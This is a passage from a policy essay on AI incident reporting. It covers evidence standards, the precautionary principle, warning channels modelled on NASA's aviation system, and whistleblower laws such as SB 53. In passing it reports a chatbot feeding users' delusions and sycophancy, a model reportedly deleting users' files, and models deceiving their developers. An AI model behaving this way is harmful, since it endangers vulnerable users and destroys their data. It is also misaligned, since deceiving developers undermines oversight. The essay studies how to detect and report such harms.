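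Some of the 15 rules are more burdensome than others. Registering a model takes a little paperwork, but an outside risk assessment could be expensive and might favour companies large enough to pay for it. Casper and colleagues reply that the major developers have already promised to do much of this.

Another objection is that the reports could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. Their answer is right if the information is good. Raw counts of reports can make a widely used product look more harmful than it is, so a reporting law should also require companies to state how many people used their product.

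### Where the two sides agree

The dispute is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. In their 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues demand strong evidence only for highly committal policy, and they also call for early warning systems and reporting of harms after launch. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor favour "evidence-seeking policies" and count mandatory reporting of adverse events among the measures that would help however AI develops. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all helped write the 2026 international report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

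They still disagree about which companies a law should cover. Several laws set a cut-off based on how much computing power was used to train a model. The 2024 statement objects that no solid evidence supports the chosen numbers and asks for more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues think a crude cut-off is good enough for process rules, because at worst some companies file unnecessary documents. This is convincing for companies that a cut-off includes by mistake, but Casper and colleagues overlook the companies it leaves out. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, which a cut-off based on training wouldn't capture.

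### What California counted as evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by a group of experts who advised Newsom after his veto, rejects the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The report accepts evidence from historical comparisons, computer simulations, and adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

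Its three main historical cases all involve early warnings. Researchers were writing about weak computer security by the 1970s, but the internet's designers had built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that was supposed to count the connected machines, and it disabled or slowed 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its insecure design was too widespread to replace.

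In the other two cases, companies hid evidence. Tobacco companies publicly emphasised doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them. Oil companies did the same with global warming. A 1968 report to their American trade association predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise by a quarter by 2000, and ExxonMobil's scientists later made largely accurate projections of warming. Outside access to this research would have helped lawmakers, which supports Casper's case for process rules.

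The tobacco case also shows the risk of acting early with a weak rule. In 1966 American cigarette packets began to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous". South Dakota had considered requiring a skull and crossbones, but the weaker federal rule prevented states from requiring stronger warnings.

The working group added three successes: pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. The US required seat belts in new cars from 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern design. Seat belts have since saved thousands of lives a year without making cars less useful.

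The six cases are a poor guide to how often early warnings are right, because the danger was real in all of them. *Late lessons from early warnings* has the same weakness. If the working group had included irradiated food or the 1976 swine flu campaign, it might have drawn more cautious lessons about acting early, though probably the same ones about disclosure. The working group acknowledges that AI companies may not behave as tobacco and oil companies did.

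### Two forms of the precautionary principle

People who want to act before the evidence is complete often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this form, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it gives no test for when a government should act. Bommasani and colleagues could accept the weak form without changing their statement.

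The strong form of the precautionary principle says that a government should forbid any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters prove it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who accepts the weak form, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every course of action, including inaction. Suppose lawmakers consider banning people with a history of psychosis from using chatbots. The strong form forbids them to allow the use, which might worsen some people's delusions, but it also forbids the ban, which might harm those who use chatbots to understand their symptoms, as some of the Danish patients seemed to do. People who think the strong form gives clear advice are usually considering only one of the risks.

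In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel replies that precaution should be proportionate. Lawmakers first have to specify how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it, to justify a precaution. They then check that the precaution is consistent, meaning that the same standard doesn't also count against it, and efficient, meaning that no other consistent measure would achieve the aim with less damage.

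If lawmakers decide to guard against any serious harm that appears in several patients' medical records, chatbots that worsen delusions meet that standard. The same standard rules out banning these chatbots if similar records show that losing access would also do serious harm. It would allow a rule requiring companies to test how their chatbots answer delusional users, because the testing would not make anyone ill.

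Steel's reply removes the contradiction from the principle, but lawmakers still have to choose the standard of evidence. If they act on any harm they can imagine, the principle will also count against almost every precaution, since almost any precaution could conceivably do harm. Requiring proof would mean waiting again. They still need to estimate how likely the harm is and compare the losses on each side, even if only roughly.

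Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, or preparing to limit damage when something goes wrong, because nobody can identify most of AI's risks before people start using it. This preference makes little practical difference to how an institution should treat warnings, since it can't limit damage it hasn't heard about.

### What personal reports can contribute to law

Lawmakers can use scattered personal reports to decide what to count, even though such reports can't establish how common a harm is. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the app Character.AI. Garcia later campaigned for SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also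 report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

This law demands figures that no parent could collect. Setzer's death and his mother's account alone gave lawmakers enough reason to require them, even without proof that a chatbot caused his death. A ban on companion chatbots would have needed much stronger evidence, including evidence about the people the chatbots help.

Lawmakers mostly hear about the cases that reach the news. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so journalists' choices determine much of what it contains. Xavier treats media reports as a possible early warning but not as a full measure of harm. Lawmakers who wrote restrictions around the most publicised cases could easily neglect a common harm that isn't newsworthy, such as people gradually losing confidence in their own decisions.

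### What companies now have to report

Newsom signed another law, SB 53, in September 2025. It is one of several new laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents. An earlier version of the bill was meant to implement the California report's recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
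| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, including one death or serious harm to one person's health | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU's duty took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

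In California, members of the public can also report incidents, through a confidential portal run by Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A report must include the reasons the incident qualifies, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. One man's breakdown doesn't qualify, so the mother in Utah couldn't have given such reasons.

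The European definition suits such cases much better, but it covers only incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly". The cause is usually the hardest part to establish, so a company that doubts its chatbot contributed to a death may decide it has nothing to report. American drug makers, by contrast, must report a patient's serious and unexpected illness within 15 days even if they don't think the drug caused it. The same rule for chatbots would bring in many reports of coincidences, but regulators could compare the reports across companies.

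Most of these duties begin only after someone has been harmed, so they wouldn't have covered the testers' unease in April 2025 or the debate about the Tumbler Ridge account that June. Wei and Heim, who study how to design reporting systems, use a definition of "incident" that also includes events that could have caused harm. A duty to report every worry would overwhelm a regulator, but a law could require each company to report yearly how many testers' objections it overruled, how many users it referred to the police, and how many of those warnings later proved right. Such a law would also settle which figures OpenAI's promised safety reports must contain.

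Outsiders will learn little from individual incident reports in California. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain them through records requests, and that even the copies for the governor and legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. Cal OES must also report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027 (California Agency Reports). A short report could mean that few serious incidents happened, that the definition excluded some, or that companies didn't report some. Lawmakers will need audits of company records to find out which.

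Lawmakers could also decide in advance how they would respond to the figures. The 2024 statement by Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that matches possible evidence to policy responses. Casper and colleagues call that proposal unworkably vague, and it is until someone sets specific thresholds. A legislature could, for example, require outside testing of any chatbot whose users show signs of psychosis at twice the rate of similar people who don't use it. Lawmakers who disagree about whether any chatbot will reach that threshold may still agree on the rule, and a company would know the requirement before its next launch.

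## How should a channel for warnings be built?

A company can report an incident to a regulator only if someone tells the company about it and the company keeps a record. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, came down too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United told its own pilots, but had no system for telling other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

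The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked NASA to run a reporting system for the whole industry. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and has received more than 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The FAA pays for the system but doesn't run it, because the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that the FAA expected its enforcement role to discourage people from trusting the system.

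A warning about AI should go through many of the same stages as a report to NASA. We can illustrate these stages with the email from the woman whose brother had stopped sleeping and thought a chatbot had chosen him for a mission.

### Receiving the warning

The first stage, intake, should keep an institution from losing warnings that don't fit its form or that people are afraid to give. ASRS accepts reports of hazards as well as incidents, so a pilot can report a confusing sign before anyone misreads it. The sister should likewise be able to write in her own words, without choosing a category or proving that the chatbot was to blame. The form could ask separately what she saw, what she thinks caused it, and whether she has heard of similar cases.

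To report a hazard, many pilots have to admit their own mistakes. The FAA encourages them to report by waiving fines and suspensions if they meet the conditions in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The violation must be inadvertent and not involve a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent the report within ten days. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rules. An AI company could make a similar promise to its engineers, since the person who approved a faulty update may know the most about it and have the most to lose by reporting it.

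Confidentiality also needs limits, and people should be able to read them before they send a warning. Under an older set of FAA rules, *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, NASA passed reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names. If a woman emails a complaints desk to say that her brother is about to hurt someone, the desk can't promise to keep her email private.

An acknowledgement lets the person who sent a warning prove that it arrived. NASA stamps each report with the date and later returns the strip that carries the pilot's name, which she can keep as proof. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 gives an organisation seven days to acknowledge an internal report and normally three months to tell the reporter what it has done. A week is too long for the sister, whose brother may be in danger tonight. The first reply should tell her where to get urgent help, without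 waiting for anyone to decide whether she is right.

### Deciding what to read first

Triage, or deciding which warnings need attention first, should prevent well-documented minor problems from crowding out serious dangers with little evidence behind them. Suppose the sister's email has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a fault that would do 100 units of harm, and a customer's complaint with complete receipts has a 95 per cent chance of revealing one that would do 1 unit. The expected harm is 5 units for the email and 0.95 for the complaint, so the desk should read the email first, although sorting by proof alone would put it second.

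At NASA, two analysts screen every report within five working days. When a report describes a hazard, they can send an alert that names no one to an organisation with the power to fix it. They have sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act and asks only that the organisation evaluate the information.

After a 2023 alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, an airport representative replied that the area met the standards but the markings could be hard to identify in bad weather. The airport decided to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Nobody had to show that the old marking had caused an accident, because repainting it was cheap. An AI company's triage staff could likewise be allowed to send an urgent warning straight to the engineers.

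### Finding a pattern in incomplete reports

A large file of complaints may give a clue that a chatbot keeps people awake, though a single email can't show it. Drug regulators have long had to work with files like this. Because many side effects go unreported, and regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, they compare the reports with each other using disproportionality statistics.

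Here is an invented file of 10,000 complaints to a chatbot company.

| | Lost sleep | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voice mode** | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| **All other features** | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |

Lost sleep makes up 4 per cent of complaints about the voice mode and 1 per cent of complaints about everything else. Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 4. If only one affected user in 50 writes in, the company can't tell how many people are losing sleep, but the ratio can still be informative as long as reporting rates are roughly similar across features and types of complaint.

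In 2001 Stephen Evans and two colleagues at the British drug regulator described a simple rule for picking out signals. It requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a difference that passes a statistical test that rules out most chance results. The reports about the voice mode meet all three conditions. In the clearest example from the 2001 paper, 41 of the 55 reports about the antibiotic rifabutin concerned uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, compared with 754 of the 592,712 reports about other drugs, a ratio of 586.

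When applied to 15 new drugs, the rule produced 481 signals. About 70 per cent were already known side effects, and 13 per cent probably came from the illness being treated. The remaining 17 per cent needed further investigation. A chatbot company should expect many signals that come from problems users already had, since people who can't sleep may be more likely to talk to a chatbot at three in the morning.

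The ratio can also hide a harm. If 500 more people complain about the price of the voice mode, lost sleep falls to 2 per cent of its complaints and the ratio falls to 2, although nobody is sleeping better. If every feature keeps people awake equally, the ratio will be 1. A company should also watch whether complaints about lost sleep rise over time, and a regulator should compare chatbots with other products. A high ratio is a reason to investigate but is not enough to restrict the product, because later studies may not confirm the harm, as with the 56 drug signals that no later study confirmed.

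### Inquiry and decision

Someone without a stake in the answer should investigate, so that the people a warning would embarrass can't dismiss it. NASA's analysts are independent, and most of them understand the work because they have been pilots, controllers or mechanics. They may phone the reporter to clear up a detail, and they combine reports about the same event so that it isn't counted more than once. But they don't investigate as a company must. An AI company needs investigators who can read the relevant chat logs and rerun conversations, and whose pay and promotion don't depend on the product manager. If the warning accuses senior executives, the investigators should come from outside the company.

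For the sister's email, they would check whether the chatbot had told her brother that he had a mission, and whether it says such things to other users. They might find that it did so only after he asked it to write a story, or that it raised the idea itself.

The company should then record its decision in writing, along with the estimated probability of harm, the responses it considered, and the evidence that would change the decision. This prevents "we couldn't prove it" from turning into "it isn't true" as the report moves up the company. It also makes a concern less likely to weaken before it reaches the people deciding, as may have happened to the worries about sycophancy raised in OpenAI's Slack channel.

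Feedback to the reporter can catch a mistake before the case closes. Suppose the investigators find no troubling conversations because they searched the wrong account. The sister can correct them only if they tell her they found nothing. Her brother's privacy limits what they can say, but they could confirm which account they checked and whether they have changed the chatbot. An anonymous reporter can get feedback too. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives people a secure inbox where they can follow their report and answer questions without revealing who they are.

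Finally, a record of dismissed warnings keeps staff from judging each new one in isolation. The Post Office's helpline told callers that nobody else had their problem, which a searchable record would have shown to be false. An AI company could decide in advance to reopen two dismissed warnings when a third similar one arrives. It would then need to contact the people who sent the first two, which ASRS is not designed to do. NASA keeps a broad category for every report but destroys the originals to protect the people who sent them. That suits pilots who have confessed to a mistake. An AI company could instead ask people whether it may contact them again, and have an outside body hold their names.

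### Do companies with busy hotlines do better?

Managers may not want a better channel if they think it will only bring them more trouble. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested this idea with nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The law has required such companies to have internal reporting systems since 2002, mainly to catch accounting fraud. But only 0.7 per cent of the reports concerned accounting, while 55 per cent concerned personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment, and 8 per cent workplace safety.

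Companies that received more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. Stubben and Welch gave figures from an earlier version of the study, covering about 900 companies, in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies whose use of their reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that heavier use of internal systems was associated with more reports to regulators.

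These results suggest, but don't prove, that reports help managers fix problems early. A well-run company may encourage its staff to speak up and also have fewer lawsuits for other reasons, such as better lawyers. The same earlier version found that companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less. Stubben and Welch adjusted for many differences between companies, but nobody assigned the systems at random. They also couldn't read the text of the reports, so they couldn't judge for themselves which were true. The study is still good evidence against treating a rise in reports as a sign that a company is getting worse. If staff at an AI company report twice as many concerns after it opens a new channel, they may simply have had those concerns already.

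In *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Stubben and Welch report that managers were 47.7 per cent more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. They suggest that people rarely file a petty complaint on someone else's behalf, and that witnesses who took part in the wrongdoing may be afraid to report it themselves. But "substantiated" here means that managers thought the report was right. *Not just hearsay and rumor*, a later paper by Stubben, Burris and colleagues, concludes that managers are more likely to find second-hand reports credible, so part of the difference may come from how managers judge reports.

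A channel should accept second-hand warnings. The inspector general of the US intelligence agencies once used a form stating that a report needed first-hand information to count as credible. A company with that rule would have to turn away a nurse whose patients describe the same chatbot behaviour. A channel should accept her report but ask where she heard each part.

### What AI has so far

Public databases already do some of this work for AI. The AI Incident Database gathers separate accounts of one event under one number, much as NASA combines reports. Its entry on Tumbler Ridge includes O'Leary's letter, and its title says that OpenAI "allegedly" did not alert the police. But the database's editors can't order a company to show them its chat logs or to reply to its users, so the database is closer to NASA's public archive than to a complete channel.

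The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from AI hazards, in which it could plausibly do so. The distinction is useful because it lets people record a danger before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't show how good the evidence is. The Utah mother's complaint describes an incident if the chatbot harmed her son, but the people running a database have to classify the complaint before anyone knows whether it did.

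In the OECD's monitor, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* classes the event as an incident because a news article reported that the model had deleted users' files. Software chose the label and wrote the explanation, which presents the article's account as fact. The page carries a warning that it should not be taken as the OECD's official view. A separate field for confidence, such as "one news report, nobody has checked the logs", would reduce the undue credibility that such a label can give a claim.

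In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' own testing isn't enough, and that outside researchers who find faults need legal protection and a clearer way to report them. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and promise not to punish good-faith research, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared infrastructure would address the problem behind the TWA 514 crash, since telling one company isn't enough if the same prompt breaks several companies' chatbots. These ideas come from computer security and work best for faults that other people can reproduce, so they would help a researcher with a list of prompts much more than a mother who saw only how her son changed.

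In 2024, OpenAI published a policy for employees on raising concerns, but a policy can't show how a company treats the people who use it. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three former workers say OpenAI fired them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they had mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but they could judge the general pattern better if OpenAI published whether employees who raise concerns leave sooner than their colleagues.

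### Protecting staff who warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for "a right to warn" about advanced AI. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they cover illegal acts and many of the risks weren't illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The signatories asked for anonymous ways to take risk-related concerns to company boards, regulators and independent experts, and set no standard of proof.

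Lawmakers have since written narrower protections.

| Rule | Who may use it | What they must believe | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, ban on retaliation | Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's AI rules | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53, internal channel | The same employees, at large developers | The same things, in good faith | In force since January 2026 |
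| EU Whistleblower Directive, for breaches of the AI Act | People who learned of the breach through their work | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Due to apply from 2 August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Reasonable belief in a security lapse, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A bill, in committee as of June 2026 |

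These rules don't require proof, and they can protect someone who turns out to be wrong. That is right, because an employee seldom has the access or time to prove anything. But the reporter must describe a fairly definite danger or breach, so the rules would be little help to a tester who can say only that a model feels off.

SB 53 sets a particularly high threshold for danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that an employee who fears that one incident could kill 49 people might not qualify for protection, because the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is higher. The law also excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Any employee can still report a suspected breach of the law, as they could under California's older rules. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports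 that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

SB 53 lets an employee use the anonymous internal channel if she warns in good faith, but it forbids retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. If she lacked reasonable cause and her name leaks, SB 53 would not protect her from being fired for a warning it allowed her to give. Good faith should be enough to protect her when she warns internally, because an internal warning that turns out to be wrong usually wastes only a few days. Public disclosure can do much more damage, so it could reasonably require stronger grounds.

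Other parts of California's law are better. Large developers must give anonymous reporters monthly updates and share the reports with their directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters because the company holds most of the records. However, the state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is little for a company with over $500 million in revenue, though an employee's lawsuit could cost it far more.

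The EU's AI Office opened its reporting tool in November 2025, but legal protection for whistleblowers was not due until August 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025). The European Commission acknowledged this gap (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*). The tool is only for people with a professional connection to an AI provider. A parent would have to use the Commission's separate *AI Act Complaint Tool*, which requires a name and a detailed description of an alleged breach of the AI Act. Few parents could tell which parts of the Act a chatbot had broken.

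The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect more people than SB 53 does. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double her lost pay, and no contract could take that right away. But the bill protects someone who reports a failure to respond appropriately to a danger, so it might not cover an employee who reports the danger itself before anyone has had a chance to respond.

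Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action on the bill between its introduction in May 2025 and June 2026. That month its sponsors offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which has a better chance of reaching a vote. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a broader bill that House members introduced in October to protect people who report wrongdoing at any workplace the Federal Trade Commission oversees.

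### Floods, lies and the people accused

An open channel will attract some people who want to hurt a rival or former boss, and anyone can now use AI to write a thousand different complaints in an afternoon. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving a flood of worthless AI-written ones.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) generally gets more than 10,000 reports a month and screens each one, but a company may not be able to screen every complaint it gets. It can group near-identical complaints and read one from each group, while recording how many each group contains. It can also let users attach the conversation they are complaining about directly from their account, which is hard to fake and takes an honest person a few seconds. Requiring an attachment would be a mistake, because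 relatives and former users often can't supply one.

The company should read a random sample of the reports it rejects, however it filters them. If a sample of 100 contains no serious reports, probably no more than 3 per cent of all rejected reports are serious. Among 10,000 rejected reports, that could still be 300, so a company that receives very many reports needs a larger sample.

Institutions should penalize people who report what they know to be false, but not people who make honest mistakes. The EU directive requires penalties for knowingly false reports, and the FAA's waiver similarly excludes deliberate violations. A tester whose warnings are worth investigating may still be wrong about five times in six. If each mistake harmed her career, she would keep quiet until she was sure. A company should also be slow to infer bad faith from an exaggerated or angry complaint, because people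 exaggerate when they are frightened.

Some warnings accuse a person, such as an engineer said to have hidden test results, and an unnecessary inquiry can harm that person in a way it can't harm a chatbot. The EU directive gives accused people the presumption of innocence and the right to be heard, and protects their identity during the investigation. An institution may need to copy the records before telling the engineer about the allegation, but it should let her answer before it reaches a decision. Under SB 53, a company doesn't have to show an accused director the quarterly reports about the accusation. That is a sensible way to protect the reporter, as long as somebody asks the director to respond to the allegation at some point.

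How old warnings are kept also matters to the people they accuse. A complaint that a chatbot encouraged delusions can stay on file indefinitely, because a similar one may arrive years later. If the company clears an engineer of hiding test results, it should remove her name from the searchable record and keep only a description of the suspected fault. Otherwise the next investigator may start by looking for more evidence against someone already suspected, as the hospital in The Hague did with Lucia de Berk.
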